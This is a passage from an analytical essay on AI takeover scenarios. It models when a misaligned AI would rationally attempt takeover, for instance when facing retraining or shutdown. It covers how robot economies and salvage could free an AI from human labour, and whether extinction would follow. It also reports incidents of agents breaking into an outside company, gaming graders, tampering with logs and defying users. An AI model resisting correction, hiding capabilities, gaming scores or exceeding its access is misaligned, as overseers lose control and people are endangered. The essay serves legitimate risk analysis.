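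Mining limits growth less than one might expect, because it makes up only about 1 percent of output and even a large rise in its cost has little effect on the total. In *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, Binder estimates that as the best deposits ran out, mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc would need two to three times as much equipment to produce the same output. Oil is the exception. Building an economy four times as large with present methods would use up most of the remaining oil, and an economy that switched to solar or nuclear power would grow more slowly.

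People disagree more about chips. One reader of Binder's calculation argued that chip production would be the main bottleneck because the industry is so complex and its equipment takes so long to make. Binder answered that chips are a small share of the equipment an economy needs, and that the economy can make up for long delays by starting more production at once. That answer is reasonable about capital, but it holds only if somebody knows how to build the new factories. Another reader suggested a partial solution: using older chips that are easier to manufacture.

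A humanoid robot needs 20 to 40 reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Denain and Rivière calculate that the world's current supply of precision reducers would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry bought any. They expect this limit to rise, because making reducers doesn't require the extreme precision or clean rooms of chipmaking.

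Two kinds of human work are probably the hardest to replace. One is expert troubleshooting in chip factories, where machines already do much of the routine work and people deal with what goes wrong. The other is varied manual work in awkward places, which robots still can't do but many people can do without much training.

The last few jobs that AI can't do would limit an AI that had killed everyone far more than they would limit economic growth. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers from the other nineteen could move to that one, and production could grow about twentyfold before it ran short of labour. By then, he thinks, someone would probably have automated the remaining task. But this argument assumes there are people to do the twentieth task. If the AI had killed everyone and that task was repairing transformers, the AI's survival would depend on learning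 to do it in time.

### How fast the robots could multiply

Binder's growth estimate starts from American government tables for 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Aluminium smelting, for example, needs electricity and ore. He adds the robots and computers that would replace the workers, then estimates that the whole system could reproduce itself about once a year if all its output went into more machines.

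Today's economy grows much more slowly because people consume about four fifths of what they produce and nobody is available to staff extra factories. Robots remove the limit on staffing. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour would earn back its cost in six weeks.

His estimate assumes no new technology and no recursive self-improvement. Trammell and Korinek's review of economic models, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), similarly finds that machines able to build more machines would raise growth dramatically even if they never improved, while automating research alone might not. So explosive industrial growth doesn't require an intelligence explosion, as long as AIs and robots can do all the work of production.

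In *The industrial explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought also estimate that robot factories would double about once a year. They expect AIs to direct human workers before this stage, and nanotechnology to make growth much faster after it.

Small differences in the doubling time have enormous effects. If there are *N*₀ robots now and the number doubles every *d* years, then after *t* years there are

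*N* = *N*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*).

Starting from one million robots, this gives:

| Doubling time | Robots after 5 years | Robots after 10 years | Years to reach a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 32 million | 1 billion | 10 |
| 2 years | 5.7 million | 32 million | 20 |
| 3 years | 3.2 million | 10 million | 30 |

Cotra thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, which even the three-year doubling time would supply within a decade. Reaching Lee's figure of 100 million to a billion would take 20 years or more at that rate. Denain and Rivière found that current robot production also has an average doubling time of three years across five types of robot, from robotic arms to drones.

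These doublings count only the robots added beyond those that replace broken ones. If each robot lasted two years, a population of one million would need about 500,000 new robots a year to stay the same size. This is why Lee emphasizes repair so much.

The economy would also take time to reach its fastest growth rate, because robots and the machine tools to make them are scarce. *The AI industrial explosion part 2* estimates that if 13 percent of output, about the share that now goes into physical capital, went into the automated sector, total output would take about five years to double.

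Forecasts of robot production differ by a factor of thousands, mostly because they assume different things about AI. IDC expects shipments of about 510,000 humanoids in 2030. Denain and Rivière consider a scenario in which robots suddenly become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, with ordinary human engineers running production. They think making 1.5 to 3 million robots a year would clearly be achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. A new factory would take at least six to nine months to build in China and usually more than two years in the West.

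Todd (2025) is far more optimistic. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, he argues that manufacturers could reach a billion robots a year within five years by converting existing plants, especially car factories, which already handle a similar weight of material. He notes at 80,000 Hours that without the car factories, growing from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take about 17 years of annual doubling. A commenter on *Once robots can do physical jobs* guesses that production could reach a billion a year within about a year of superintelligence.

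Estimates based on the weight of materials can miss shortages of particular parts. Building a billion humanoid robots a year would take about two thousand times the present supply of some gear reducers. Denain and Rivière's estimate best fits a scenario of gradual progress, because it doesn't rely on a superintelligence to solve such problems. If their lower figures are right and the robots are good enough, there could be a million capable robots by about 2030. By 2036, the date in Cotra's forecast, there would be 64 million if the number doubled every year, or 4 million if it doubled every three years.

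### Whether an AI could take a shortcut

Alexey Turchin argues in *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* that an AI could rule the world without humans only if it had infrastructure that works without them. Ordinary robot factories are slow to build and easy to see, so people could attack them before they were finished. He thinks this is why Yudkowsky's version of the danger relies on nanotechnology, microscopic machines that copy themselves and could spread unnoticed until they were ready to make human workers unnecessary.

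Many people doubt that such machines are possible, and many also doubt superintelligence, so Turchin imagined a world with neither. An AI gains power in one country by working through human front men, and robots there build more robots. It attacks the rest of the world only after this, using biological and nuclear weapons and drones. He guessed that building the robot economy might take about a year, although it would have to grow to about the size of the world economy and would be hard to hide.

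A year looks much too short. Building one factory could take most of that time, and Binder expects electricity generation to take several years to double. Foreign governments would have plenty of time to notice an industrial boom of that size. One possible reply is that the AI would only have to hide its plans for the robots, not the boom itself, because humans would want the robots for their own reasons and would pay for them.

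Another reply is that the AI could take power before it was self-sufficient and make the surviving humans work. Lee agrees that people wearing cameras and earpieces could carry out an AI's instructions, and thinks this would be technically possible a decade or more before robots could do everything. But he hopes people would not put up with it, and tens of millions of unwilling workers could strike or quietly damage the machines. Until it had enough robots, the AI would also need some humans to guard the others. While it depended on human workers, it would have a strong reason to keep many people alive.

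An AI might also survive by salvaging equipment that humans left behind. Suppose everyone died and one capable AI remained, running on a solar-powered chip and controlling two robots. The power grid would probably fail within days or weeks, but solar panels can last 25 to 30 years. The robots could collect more panels and chips from houses and data centres, and each chip could run another copy of the AI. They could also build crude new robots from car parts.

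Sceptics object that each generation of improvised robots would be less precise than the one before, while the original robots wore out. Chips are an even bigger problem, because robots can't make new ones from scrap. If the AI collected 20 million chips and 10 percent failed each year, about half would remain after seven years and a tenth after 22. It would have to restart chip production before then, and Lee thought that might take humans decades even with the factories intact.

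The AI could also use simpler methods. Electron-beam lithography, which draws circuits with a beam of electrons, is far too slow for mass production, but its machines are much simpler than today's most advanced lithography machines. An AI without competitors could build many of them and wait. Salvage might therefore work for a patient AI with thousands of robots and a good stock of chips. It would still be a serious gamble compared with waiting until factories could run without people, and an attack that wrecked cities and data centres would destroy much of what the AI planned to salvage.

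In principle, biology offers the fastest way to replace human workers. Bacteria can copy themselves within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen, without mines or machine tools, so self-replicating machines don't violate any law of nature. A comment on *The industrial explosion* suggests breeding small organisms that multiply like fruit flies, which can double their total mass every one to three days, and then combining them into large biological robots that build ordinary factories. At one doubling every two days, a kilogram would become more than a million tonnes in 60 days. That growth would require a million tonnes of food, though, and nobody knows how to combine insects into a robot that can do construction work.

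Cotra can imagine AIs in a data centre directing people and robots in laboratory research that leads to small, partly biological machines, and she thinks it would be hard to show that the chance of this is very low. Lee doesn't rule it out, but he thinks it might need a new kind of technology that would take decades to develop. They disagree about how quickly AIs much more intelligent than the best humans could invent something radically new. Without an intelligence explosion, such AIs might not exist for a long time, so this route is less likely. If it did work, counting robots and factories would give little warning.

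## Would an AI that might lose try?

An AI that people improved step by step probably can't be sure of winning, unlike the AI in the classic accounts that emerges from an intelligence explosion. It may have money, factories and many copies of itself, but it still faces armies, rival AIs and people who could switch it off. A failed takeover could leave it with nothing it wants, so a mere possibility of success isn't enough reason to try.

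### What a rational attempt requires

Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher who set out a six-premise argument about power-seeking AI in 2021, later listed the conditions under which an AI would rationally try to take over the world. Some concern how it makes decisions. It must be able to compare plans, act on the one it chooses, and stick to it long enough to carry it out. It must also think of taking over, whereas a friend you ask to fetch a coffee never considers conquering the world to make sure you get it.

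To attempt a takeover, an AI must also care about results in the world, and over a period long enough for the takeover to succeed and benefit it. An AI that wants coffee within five minutes gains nothing from a plan that takes a year.

Finally, the AI must prefer its best takeover plan to its best peaceful plan. Carlsmith says this depends on how well the AI would do without a takeover, how much it would value the world it ended up ruling, how strongly it objects to what a takeover would require (such as lying or killing), how likely it is to succeed, and how bad failure would be.

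Carlsmith points out that the classic arguments, such as Bostrom's, can mostly ignore what might deter an AI from trying, because they assume it could take over very easily and by many different routes. The possibility of failure hardly matters when success is nearly certain, and with so many routes available, an AI that refuses to lie can find one that involves nothing it counts as lying. Even a trivial aim can then justify a takeover. In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI whose task is to make at least one paperclip takes over the world so that it can keep checking that it has made one. Carlsmith notes that a 1 percent risk of losing the paperclip would make this plan much less appealing.

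An AI with few routes to power may also have to take a bad one. Carlsmith compares such an AI to someone who would gladly accept the keys to a flourishing kingdom but could only get the kingdom by bombing it flat.

### The choice in numbers

Suppose the AI values a successful takeover at 1, a failed one at 0, and continued cooperation with humans at *s*, somewhere in between. If its chance of success is *p*, trying is worth

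*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*,

so it tries if *p* is greater than *s*. The same AI could be harmless or dangerous depending on what it expects from cooperation.

| The AI's situation | Value of cooperating (*s*) | With a 5 percent chance of success | With a 50 percent chance | With a 90 percent chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It has modest aims, which people mostly let it pursue | 0.8 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Tries |
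| It wants everything | 0.1 | Cooperates | Tries | Tries |
| It expects humans to shut it down or retrain it | 0.02 | Tries | Tries | Tries |

The third AI would accept a one-in-forty chance of success. Even an AI with modest aims could be in this position, because it would lose those aims if its developer retrained it. If a company discovered that such an AI was misaligned and let it know that it would be replaced, this could move the AI from the first row to the third.

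Carlsmith's other considerations change the thresholds. If the AI objects to killing enough to count it as a loss of 0.3, whether or not it wins, the AI that wants everything needs a 40 percent chance of winning instead of 10 percent. If the war would halve the world's value to the AI, every threshold doubles. The AI with modest aims would then never try, because even certain victory would be worth only 0.5 to it, less than the 0.8 it gets from cooperation.

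People disagree about which row most misaligned AIs would be in. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) discusses the argument that extreme power generally serves an AI's goal no better than moderate power, so even an AI that pursues its goal very efficiently would stop seeking more at some point. The paper argues that this is doubtful, because many goals are open-ended and more resources would always help. Calculating the digits of pi is open-ended in this way, unlike running a profitable bakery. Companies mostly train AI on tasks that come to an end, which is some reason to expect modest aims, but training doesn't guarantee that an AI's aims will match its tasks.

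### Waiting for better odds

The AI can also wait. Suppose its chance of success is 30 percent now and would be 60 percent next year, but it has a chance *r* of losing its opportunity before then, because its developer retrains it or a rival AI takes over first. Its chance of success if it waits is then (1 − *r*) × 60 percent. Suppose also that losing the opportunity is as bad as failing. If *r* is 20 percent, waiting gives the AI a 48 percent chance, so it does better to wait. If *r* is 60 percent, waiting gives it only a 24 percent chance, and an AI that would gain little from cooperation does better to act now.

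Without an intelligence explosion, an individual AI often has less to gain from waiting. Its money and influence may grow, but its abilities stay roughly the same, and its developer will probably replace it with a better model soon. Waiting makes more sense if the AI expects its successors to share its aims.

A patient AI behaves well until its odds of taking over are good. An impatient one is more likely to try, but also more likely to fail, and its failure would warn people about other AIs. Replacing AIs frequently leaves them less time to wait, so it might lead to more takeover attempts, each with a smaller chance of success.

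### The case for a bargain

Most disputes between countries don't end in war. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein uses a standard model from political science to explain why. In the model, two sides compete for a pot of resources, and fighting would destroy some of it. If each side has a 50 percent chance of winning and a war would destroy 20 percent of the pot, each can expect 40 percent of the original pot, on average, from fighting (0.5 × 0.8). Both would prefer any division that gives each of them more than 40 percent, such as an even split.

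A capable AI might not need a special treaty, because it could legally sell its work, buy whatever it wanted, and become much richer than any human. A war would put that wealth at risk, and other AIs with property to protect would have reason to oppose the war. Humans also have very different values from one another, yet most don't try to conquer their neighbours.

Humans can own what they earn, but an AI currently can't, and its owner can delete it at any time. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that this legal situation pushes humans and AIs towards conflict. In their model, an "attack" by humans includes shutting an AI down or retraining it. An attack by the AI is anything that would stop humans from pursuing their goals.

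| | Humans leave the AI alone | Humans attack |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI leaves humans alone** | 3,000 each | AI 0, humans 5,000 |
| **The AI attacks** | AI 5,000, humans 0 | 1,000 each |

Humans and the AI each do better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. Threatening the AI with punishment does little to deter it, because it already expects humans to shut it down. A promise not to shut it down isn't very credible, because humans would gain by breaking it later.

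Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. People could then, for example, give an AI computing power in exchange for a cancer cure. Both sides would gain from each trade, and an attack would end all future trades.

Suppose, for illustration, that trade raised the value of peace from 3,000 to 6,000 for each side. An AI that was sure of peace would no longer want to attack, since 6,000 is more than 5,000. But an AI that expected humans to attack would still do better by attacking too. If *q* is the chance that humans keep the peace, the AI should keep it when

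6,000*q* > 5,000*q* + 1,000(1 − *q*),

which is true when *q* is above 50 percent. If trade made peace worth 20,000 to each side, a *q* of just over 6 percent would be enough. Large gains from trade therefore make peace possible even when the two sides hardly trust each other.

Salib and Goldstein think people might have something to sell for a long time, even to an AI that was better than them at everything. An AI whose time is very valuable may gain by paying people to maintain its servers while it does something more important. It stops gaining if feeding and housing those people uses energy that it needs more than their work.

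They expect rights to make a difference mainly for AIs of moderate power, which could threaten humanity but might lose. Humans can control weaker AIs anyway, and a sufficiently powerful AI has nothing to fear from a war with humans and nothing to gain from trading with them. Without an intelligence explosion, AIs could stay moderately powerful for years, so the proposal fits this scenario better than the classic one, in which AI improves itself rapidly.

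Rights could also help an AI leave that range. Property raises *s* in the earlier calculation, but the AI could spend it on raising *p*. Salib and Goldstein would therefore forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight or to invest in weapons and political influence. They also oppose giving AIs a right to copy themselves or to keep their activities private. An AI with property would have something to lose by breaking these rules, but the rules would work only while humans could detect and punish violations.

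### When agreements fail

Goldstein himself thinks the usual reasons for peace might not apply between humans and AIs. A bargain is possible only if the two sides roughly agree on each side's chance of winning. If each thought it had a 70 percent chance of winning a war that would destroy 20 percent of the resources at stake, each would demand at least 56 percent of them, and no division could satisfy both. Such disagreement is likely, because humans and AIs have never fought a war and benchmark scores don't translate into a chance of victory.

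AIs might also have reasons to hide what they can do. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) shows that if humans would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable, even a well-intentioned AI might pretend to be weaker so it could continue its work. Humans who discovered that an AI had hidden its abilities could then infer little about its intentions.

A change in power can prevent a bargain even when both sides know the odds. Suppose humans and an AI have one pot to divide this year and another next year. A war this year would settle who gets both, and a war in either year would destroy a fifth of whatever was at stake. Humans have a 90 percent chance of winning now but would have only 10 percent next year. Fighting now is worth 1.44 pots to them (2 × 0.9 × 0.8). If they wait, the AI could expect 0.72 of next year's pot from a war, so it would leave them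 at most 0.28. Even if it gave them all of this year's pot, peace would be worth only 1.28 to them. The AI could promise them more, but they couldn't hold it to that promise. An AI that understood this might attack first.

One of Goldstein's real examples is Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, meant to keep Iraq from developing nuclear weapons. He gives three reasons to expect similar shifts in power between humans and AIs: developers keep adding data and computing power, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and AIs may improve themselves. Only the last depends on recursive self-improvement. But Goldstein also cites research suggesting that rational opponents can often avoid war if power changes gradually, presumably because they can keep adjusting the terms. Bargaining is therefore more promising without an intelligence explosion, as long as new abilities don't arrive in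 large jumps.

Some disputes are hard to settle at any speed because the parties are bargaining over power. If an AI agrees to an off switch, it becomes weaker in every later negotiation. Even a limited right to improve itself would make it stronger.

Humans and AIs might also find it harder than countries do to keep a war limited. Countries sometimes spare each other's civilians because each has civilians of its own to protect. An AI may have no civilians or cities, so humans would have nothing similar to spare in exchange for the safety of their own. Goldstein suggests giving AIs something comparable to protect, perhaps a territory such as Antarctica.

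Mohseni is more pessimistic about trade in the long run. In his model, what humans can get through trade depends on how much output an AI would lose without them, not on how intelligent it is. If it could produce 95 percent as much without them, it would trade them at most 5 percent of the resources for their help. If people needed 10 percent to live as well as they did before AI, trade alone wouldn't provide enough. They could still get the other 5 percent by threatening the AI with large enough losses, but the AI would then be better off without them.

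The date at which AIs can do without human workers therefore matters for peace as well as for survival. Until then, *s* may be fairly high for an AI that people let trade. After that, the AI has less to gain from people each year. Mohseni recommends binding AIs to agreements while humans still have bargaining power, though he acknowledges that a later AI might outthink whoever enforces those agreements.

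One counter-argument is that an AI that no longer needs people would also have less reason to harm them. Mohseni accepts this if the AI can get what it wants without taking anything people have. But an AI with unlimited aims would want people's land and energy, and it could outbid them for both without starting a war.

### AIs that do not calculate

All these models assume that AIs weigh their options sensibly. Real AIs could misjudge their chances or act on habits they picked up in training. Some might try even when the attempt was foolish by their own standards, and with enough AIs, one of these attempts could succeed. If a hundred AIs each made an independent attempt with a 2 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 87 percent (1 − 0.98^100). In practice, the first failures would put people on their guard, so later attempts would probably have worse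 odds.

AIs could also take resources from humans without any AI deciding on a takeover. In another of Mohseni's models, AIs that keep more resources make more copies of themselves. Suppose one variant leaves a tenth of its resources to humans and another leaves nothing. The second spreads faster unless people catch it often enough. If it loses half its resources when caught, people have to catch it at least 20 percent of the time. This is harder if the monitors are AIs from the same population, because the variant that leaves nothing also spreads among the monitors.

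### What present systems seem to want

OpenAI's models intruded on Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation in July 2026. OpenAI says the models were trying to complete cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. The company also found that its training may have encouraged this behavior. Models had sometimes received rewards after getting round obstacles in ways their developers never intended.

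According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), METR and Redwood Research found that the agents worked together for days to trick the scoring system into accepting cheated answers, and even tried to tamper with logs. Their purpose, however, was to do well on a test.

Researchers at Redwood call this kind of motive "score-seeking". A score-seeking AI wants the highest score from whatever is grading its current work, regardless of its instructions or side effects. The researchers consider it less dangerous than an AI that hides its aims to carry out a long-term plan. A score-seeker has little reason to sabotage future safety research, and because it doesn't much care whether anyone catches it afterwards, people will probably get more warnings.

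They still think score-seeking could lead to a takeover. For a sufficiently capable AI, the surest way to get a high score might be to disempower everyone who could lower it. They also doubt that OpenAI's training had rewarded a model for breaking into an outside company. If it hadn't, the agents were willing to do something quite new for the sake of a score, and an AI might attempt a takeover without having practised one. OpenAI's finding that the models had learned to get round smaller obstacles in training weakens this inference somewhat.

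The earlier calculation suggests that a score-seeker would be most dangerous when it can't get full marks honestly, because cooperation is then worth almost nothing to it and it may try anything. OpenAI's agents were in that position when they faced problems they could not solve legitimately. When a score-seeker can get full marks honestly, cooperation is worth nearly 1 to it, so a risky takeover would be a poor way to gain a little more certainty. A takeover would also take far longer than most tests, so an AI that cares only about its score on the current test fails Carlsmith's condition about time. This protection weakens as companies give AIs projects that last for months.

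The computer scientist Cal Newport objects that the incident revealed no "rogue" agent, because the evaluation was designed to test exactly this kind of intrusion, and he blames OpenAI's sloppiness. The skill was indeed no surprise, but the agents used it on a company that was not a target of the test. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh told Fortune (2026) that he saw no sign of scheming or of attempts to mislead users. The later investigation did find attempts to mislead the scoring system. Still, cheating on a test is very different from feigning loyalty for months to gain power, and one incident can't show that the agents have a lasting drive for power.

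Claude also attacked real systems during cybersecurity exercises. Anthropic judged its behaviour misaligned but narrow. Each incident involved a single copy of Claude, which kept trying to solve the exercise it had been given and never hid the evidence. In some cases Claude tried to stop the task. But when Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of harm and still took offensive actions.

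Anthropic published that transcript so that others could build on its analysis. The company thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The incidents still suggest that Claude's objections to crossing a boundary can be weak when it is trying to finish a task, though they don't show that it would value ruling the world.

Some constructed tests come closer to showing that models have aims beyond the task. On its Alignment Science blog, Anthropic describes models that acted against a user's instructions to protect another model, influence an evaluation or steer a human colleague. In earlier tests, leading models had taken harmful actions in scenarios involving blackmail, corporate espionage and murder, although Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests. A model that protects another against its user's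 instructions has some preference about the future beyond its own score. But a test in which the model loses nothing by disobeying can't show how much it would risk for that preference.

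## Would everyone die?

An AI takeover would by definition end human control of the future, but it wouldn't necessarily kill everyone. Holden Karnofsky counted forcibly containing everyone as one way of defeating humanity, and Paul Christiano's 2021 story leaves open whether people end up dead or powerless. Even if both are right about who would win, neither has shown that everyone would die.

### Extinction, collapse and disempowerment

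*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three outcomes. In extinction, no member of *Homo sapiens* is left alive. In an irreversible collapse, people survive but permanently lose the ability to keep or rebuild a viable civilisation. In permanent disempowerment, humanity has no real influence over its long-term future and no realistic way to regain it, even if people are numerous and rich.

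An example of collapse would be ten million people left farming with hand tools, unable ever to rebuild industry. Disempowerment could happen even with eight billion people living comfortably, if AIs made every important decision and nobody could overrule them. The outcomes can overlap, since AIs could also rule the ten million farmers, and none of them has to come before the others.

Extinction needs its own explanation because people live in very different places and don't all depend equally on modern infrastructure. A financial crash, a regional war or even an unprecedented global disaster would leave many of them alive. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore ask anyone who predicts extinction to show why rescue, adaptation and plain survival would all fail. A claim of permanent collapse needs similar support, because a society that hasn't recovered after a century may still recover in the next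 one unless something prevents it, as a hostile AI that stayed in power could.

They also separate the danger into two parts:

*P*(any of the three outcomes) = *P*(catastrophe) × (1 − *Q*) + *P*(any of the three without a catastrophe),

where *Q* is the chance that humanity avoids all three outcomes if a catastrophe happens. Suppose a catastrophe has a 10 percent chance and *Q* is 80 percent. The first part is then 2 percent. If there is also a 3 percent chance that people gradually hand over control for good without any disaster, the total is 5 percent, and most of it comes from a path on which nobody has to die. These numbers are invented, but they show how someone could be quite worried about AI and still think extinction unlikely.

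### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, led the most direct attempt to find out whether AI could cause human extinction, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He describes the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and his colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They tried to prove themselves wrong by looking for counterexamples in nuclear war, disease and climate change. They didn't count a collapse of society as extinction, and they asked only whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try.

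They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. The world has more than 12,000 warheads, but even if an AI launched them all, the explosions couldn't reach everyone. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland. The war would be cataclysmic, but some people would probably survive.

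The team was less sure about disease. Vermeer calls it a plausible extinction threat, but the report is more guarded. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's conclusion that the team could not determine whether extinction was likely but could not rule it out. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood the danger. An AI would have to reach them some other way, after the society that maintained its power stations had collapsed.

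Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, because people could move, if necessary to the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and the team concluded that deliberately releasing enough of them could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. They called this "a true extinction threat", which might refute their hypothesis, though they found it unclear how AI would be instrumental in it. Whoever did it would also have to hide a very large industrial operation from the rest of the world.

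In all three cases, an AI would need the aim of causing extinction, control of the physical systems involved, the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough, and the ability to keep running without people. Vermeer writes that an attempt would fail if any were missing. He thinks extinction would be immensely hard to bring about, but he doesn't consider the idea absurd. He allows that someone might build an AI with all four capabilities by accident.

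None of the four requires recursive self-improvement. Cotra and Lee disagree about the last. If Lee is right that it will take about 50 years, an AI built before then could not eliminate humanity and survive.

The requirement of intent is more doubtful. It makes sense for the methods studied, since nobody would complete any of them by mistake. But an AI that already ruled the Earth might kill people without meaning to, just as people drown animals when they flood a valley to make a reservoir.

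### Counting the survivors

Killing nearly everyone is much easier than killing everyone, as a little arithmetic shows:

| Share of people killed | Survivors out of 8 billion |
|---|---|
| 90% | 800 million |
| 99% | 80 million |
| 99.99% | 800,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,000 |
| 99.99999999% | Fewer than one |

According to Vermeer, a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. A disaster that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would still leave about 800,000 people alive.

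The RAND team acknowledges that an attacker could combine several methods. If two attacks each killed 99 percent of the people exposed to them, and their effects were independent, 800,000 people would be left. The effects probably wouldn't be independent, because anyone who survived the first attack by living somewhere remote or being well prepared would also be harder to reach with the second. But the team also warns, in a passage quoted by The Sociable, that a small population would be far more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe, so a group large enough to recover might still die out.

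The time available to an AI could matter more than the force of its first attack. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, argues that conquerors seldom begin by killing everyone. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly one in 8,000 of the country's nine million inhabitants. An AI that had gained control in a similar way could then cause extinction by any means and take as long as it needed.

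Suppose 800,000 people survived a takeover and the AI's machines found and killed half of those remaining each year. Fewer than one would be left after 20 years. If the machines killed a tenth each year, reaching that point would take about 130 years, ignoring births. If they killed only 2 percent a year and births added 2 percent, the population would roughly hold steady. Whether everyone died would therefore depend largely on how well people could hide from sensors and drones for generations, and on whether the AI kept looking.

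RAND's cases cover this only in part. RAND considered what an AI would have to do about isolated communities after a first attack, but it studied an AI that starts in today's world, surrounded by people who could discover and stop it. An AI that had already won would face fewer constraints. For example, it wouldn't have to hide its factories if nobody could do anything about them.

A reader of the reply objected that this changes the question, because RAND had deliberately limited its study to methods of extinction. That is a fair defence of the study, but a study that narrow offers little reassurance about what would happen after a takeover. The Dutch example also has weaknesses. When the Netherlands surrendered, most of its people expected to survive the occupation, and people who expected extermination would have less reason to give up. Germany also lost control of the country within five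 years.

### Why an AI in power might kill people

One of the two reasons Nate Soares gives in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) for why an AI completely indifferent to humans would kill us is that people need land, energy and materials that the AI could use for something else. He points out that it could mine asteroids and still take Earth's resources. If it built enough equipment around the Sun to capture all the sunlight, the Earth would freeze even if the AI never touched it.

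His other reason is that people who have built one superintelligence could build another. Humans themselves might be no threat to the AI, but a second superintelligence could be, and killing humans might be easier than preparing for one.

Burning all life on Earth for fuel would give an AI only about as much energy as ten days of sunlight, based on a per-square-metre figure that Soares recalled without rechecking. The side effects of industry seem more likely to kill people. An AI without self-improvement might never surround the Sun with solar collectors, but it could cover farmland with solar panels and factories, and its machines could tolerate heat and pollution that people can't.

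A modestly superhuman AI would also be in more danger from people than a vastly superhuman one, which could probably keep every human under guard using a trivial share of its resources. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt writes that less powerful AIs are more likely to kill a large share of humanity, because they would find it harder to be confident of victory without doing so. They might also kill people afterwards to make their hold on power more secure. The presence of several rogue AIs would make it more likely that at least one stood to gain from mass death. Even a failed takeover attempt could kill a great many people.

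Rivalry between AIs could also make them less willing to protect people. An AI that ruled alone would lose almost nothing by delaying its plans a few days to keep people safe, but in a war with an equal, that delay could decide the outcome. Without an intelligence explosion, several AIs would probably have similar abilities, so this may be one of the more serious dangers in the slow scenario.

The danger would probably change over time. An AI would gain most from killing people once it no longer needed their work but they could still hurt it. Much later, when people could no longer hurt it, its industry might still make the planet unfit for them to live on.

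### Why it might spare them

Greenblatt estimates that keeping humans alive would probably slow an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He also estimates that the AI would give up well under a billionth of the resources that AIs could eventually reach in space. Even an extremely weak preference for keeping people alive might therefore be enough to save them from the side effects of that expansion.

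That calculation applies to an AI that expects to spread across the galaxy and is willing to wait. An AI confined to the Earth, or one that cared mostly about the next few decades, would give up a much larger share of what it could have to keep people alive. Farms now take up nearly half of the world's habitable land. The AI could feed people from less land than that, but it would still give up far more than a billionth of its potential resources. Greenblatt recognises impatience as an exception, but adds that impatient AIs would also gain less from a takeover and be more willing to make deals.

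An AI wouldn't have a reason to spare humanity just because doing so would take few of its resources. The Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. The same share of a $170 billion fortune is $77, and very rich people don't send $77 to everyone who would like it. The outcome depends on whether the AI would care about humans at all.

In *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, Yudkowsky accepts that an AI would need to care about people only "by a very tiny fraction" to spare them. But he thinks making it care a little is as hard as making it care completely. He compares this to making a computer run Windows 11 for a tiny fraction of the time, which would still require somebody to write all of Windows 11. Soares similarly thinks a little concern is almost as hard to achieve as full alignment.

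Christiano disagrees. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?*, a September 2024 discussion, reports his argument that AIs may well be somewhat nice to people, as people are somewhat nice to animals. The person who started the discussion felt the dispute was unresolved even after Yudkowsky's essay arguing that superintelligences shouldn't be expected to leave Earth a little sunlight.

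Yudkowsky's comparison is weaker because developers don't have to write an AI's concern for people line by line. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about caring for others, and developers then reward them for being considerate. An AI trained this way might still seize power, but it might also have some concern for people. That concern could be misdirected. A reader of Greenblatt's notes suggested that a takeover by such an AI would nearly always end with crude simulated humans constantly telling it "amazing work!!!"

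It could also be enough to save the species but not most people. Soares points out that the number of horses fell dramatically after the car was invented, and that the remaining ones exist largely because some people enjoy having them around. Greenblatt gives a bleaker example, in which an AI boils the oceans but keeps humans alive in a shelter, because that takes fewer resources than preserving the Earth.

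Trade would protect people only while their work was worth more to the AI than the land and energy that kept them alive. Soares adds that a sufficiently capable AI could use those resources to build a better trading partner than humans.

An AI might also spare humans because of what others would want. Greenblatt considers that the AI might one day meet aliens who would have wanted humans to survive, and who would reward it for having spared them. It might also suspect that it is in a simulation whose makers are watching how it behaves. Nobody has any evidence about what such beings would want, so these arguments are hard to weigh. More ordinary caution might matter sooner. Killing everyone is irreversible, so an AI that wasn't completely sure its robots could handle every emergency might keep some people as insurance.

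### How many people would die in a takeover

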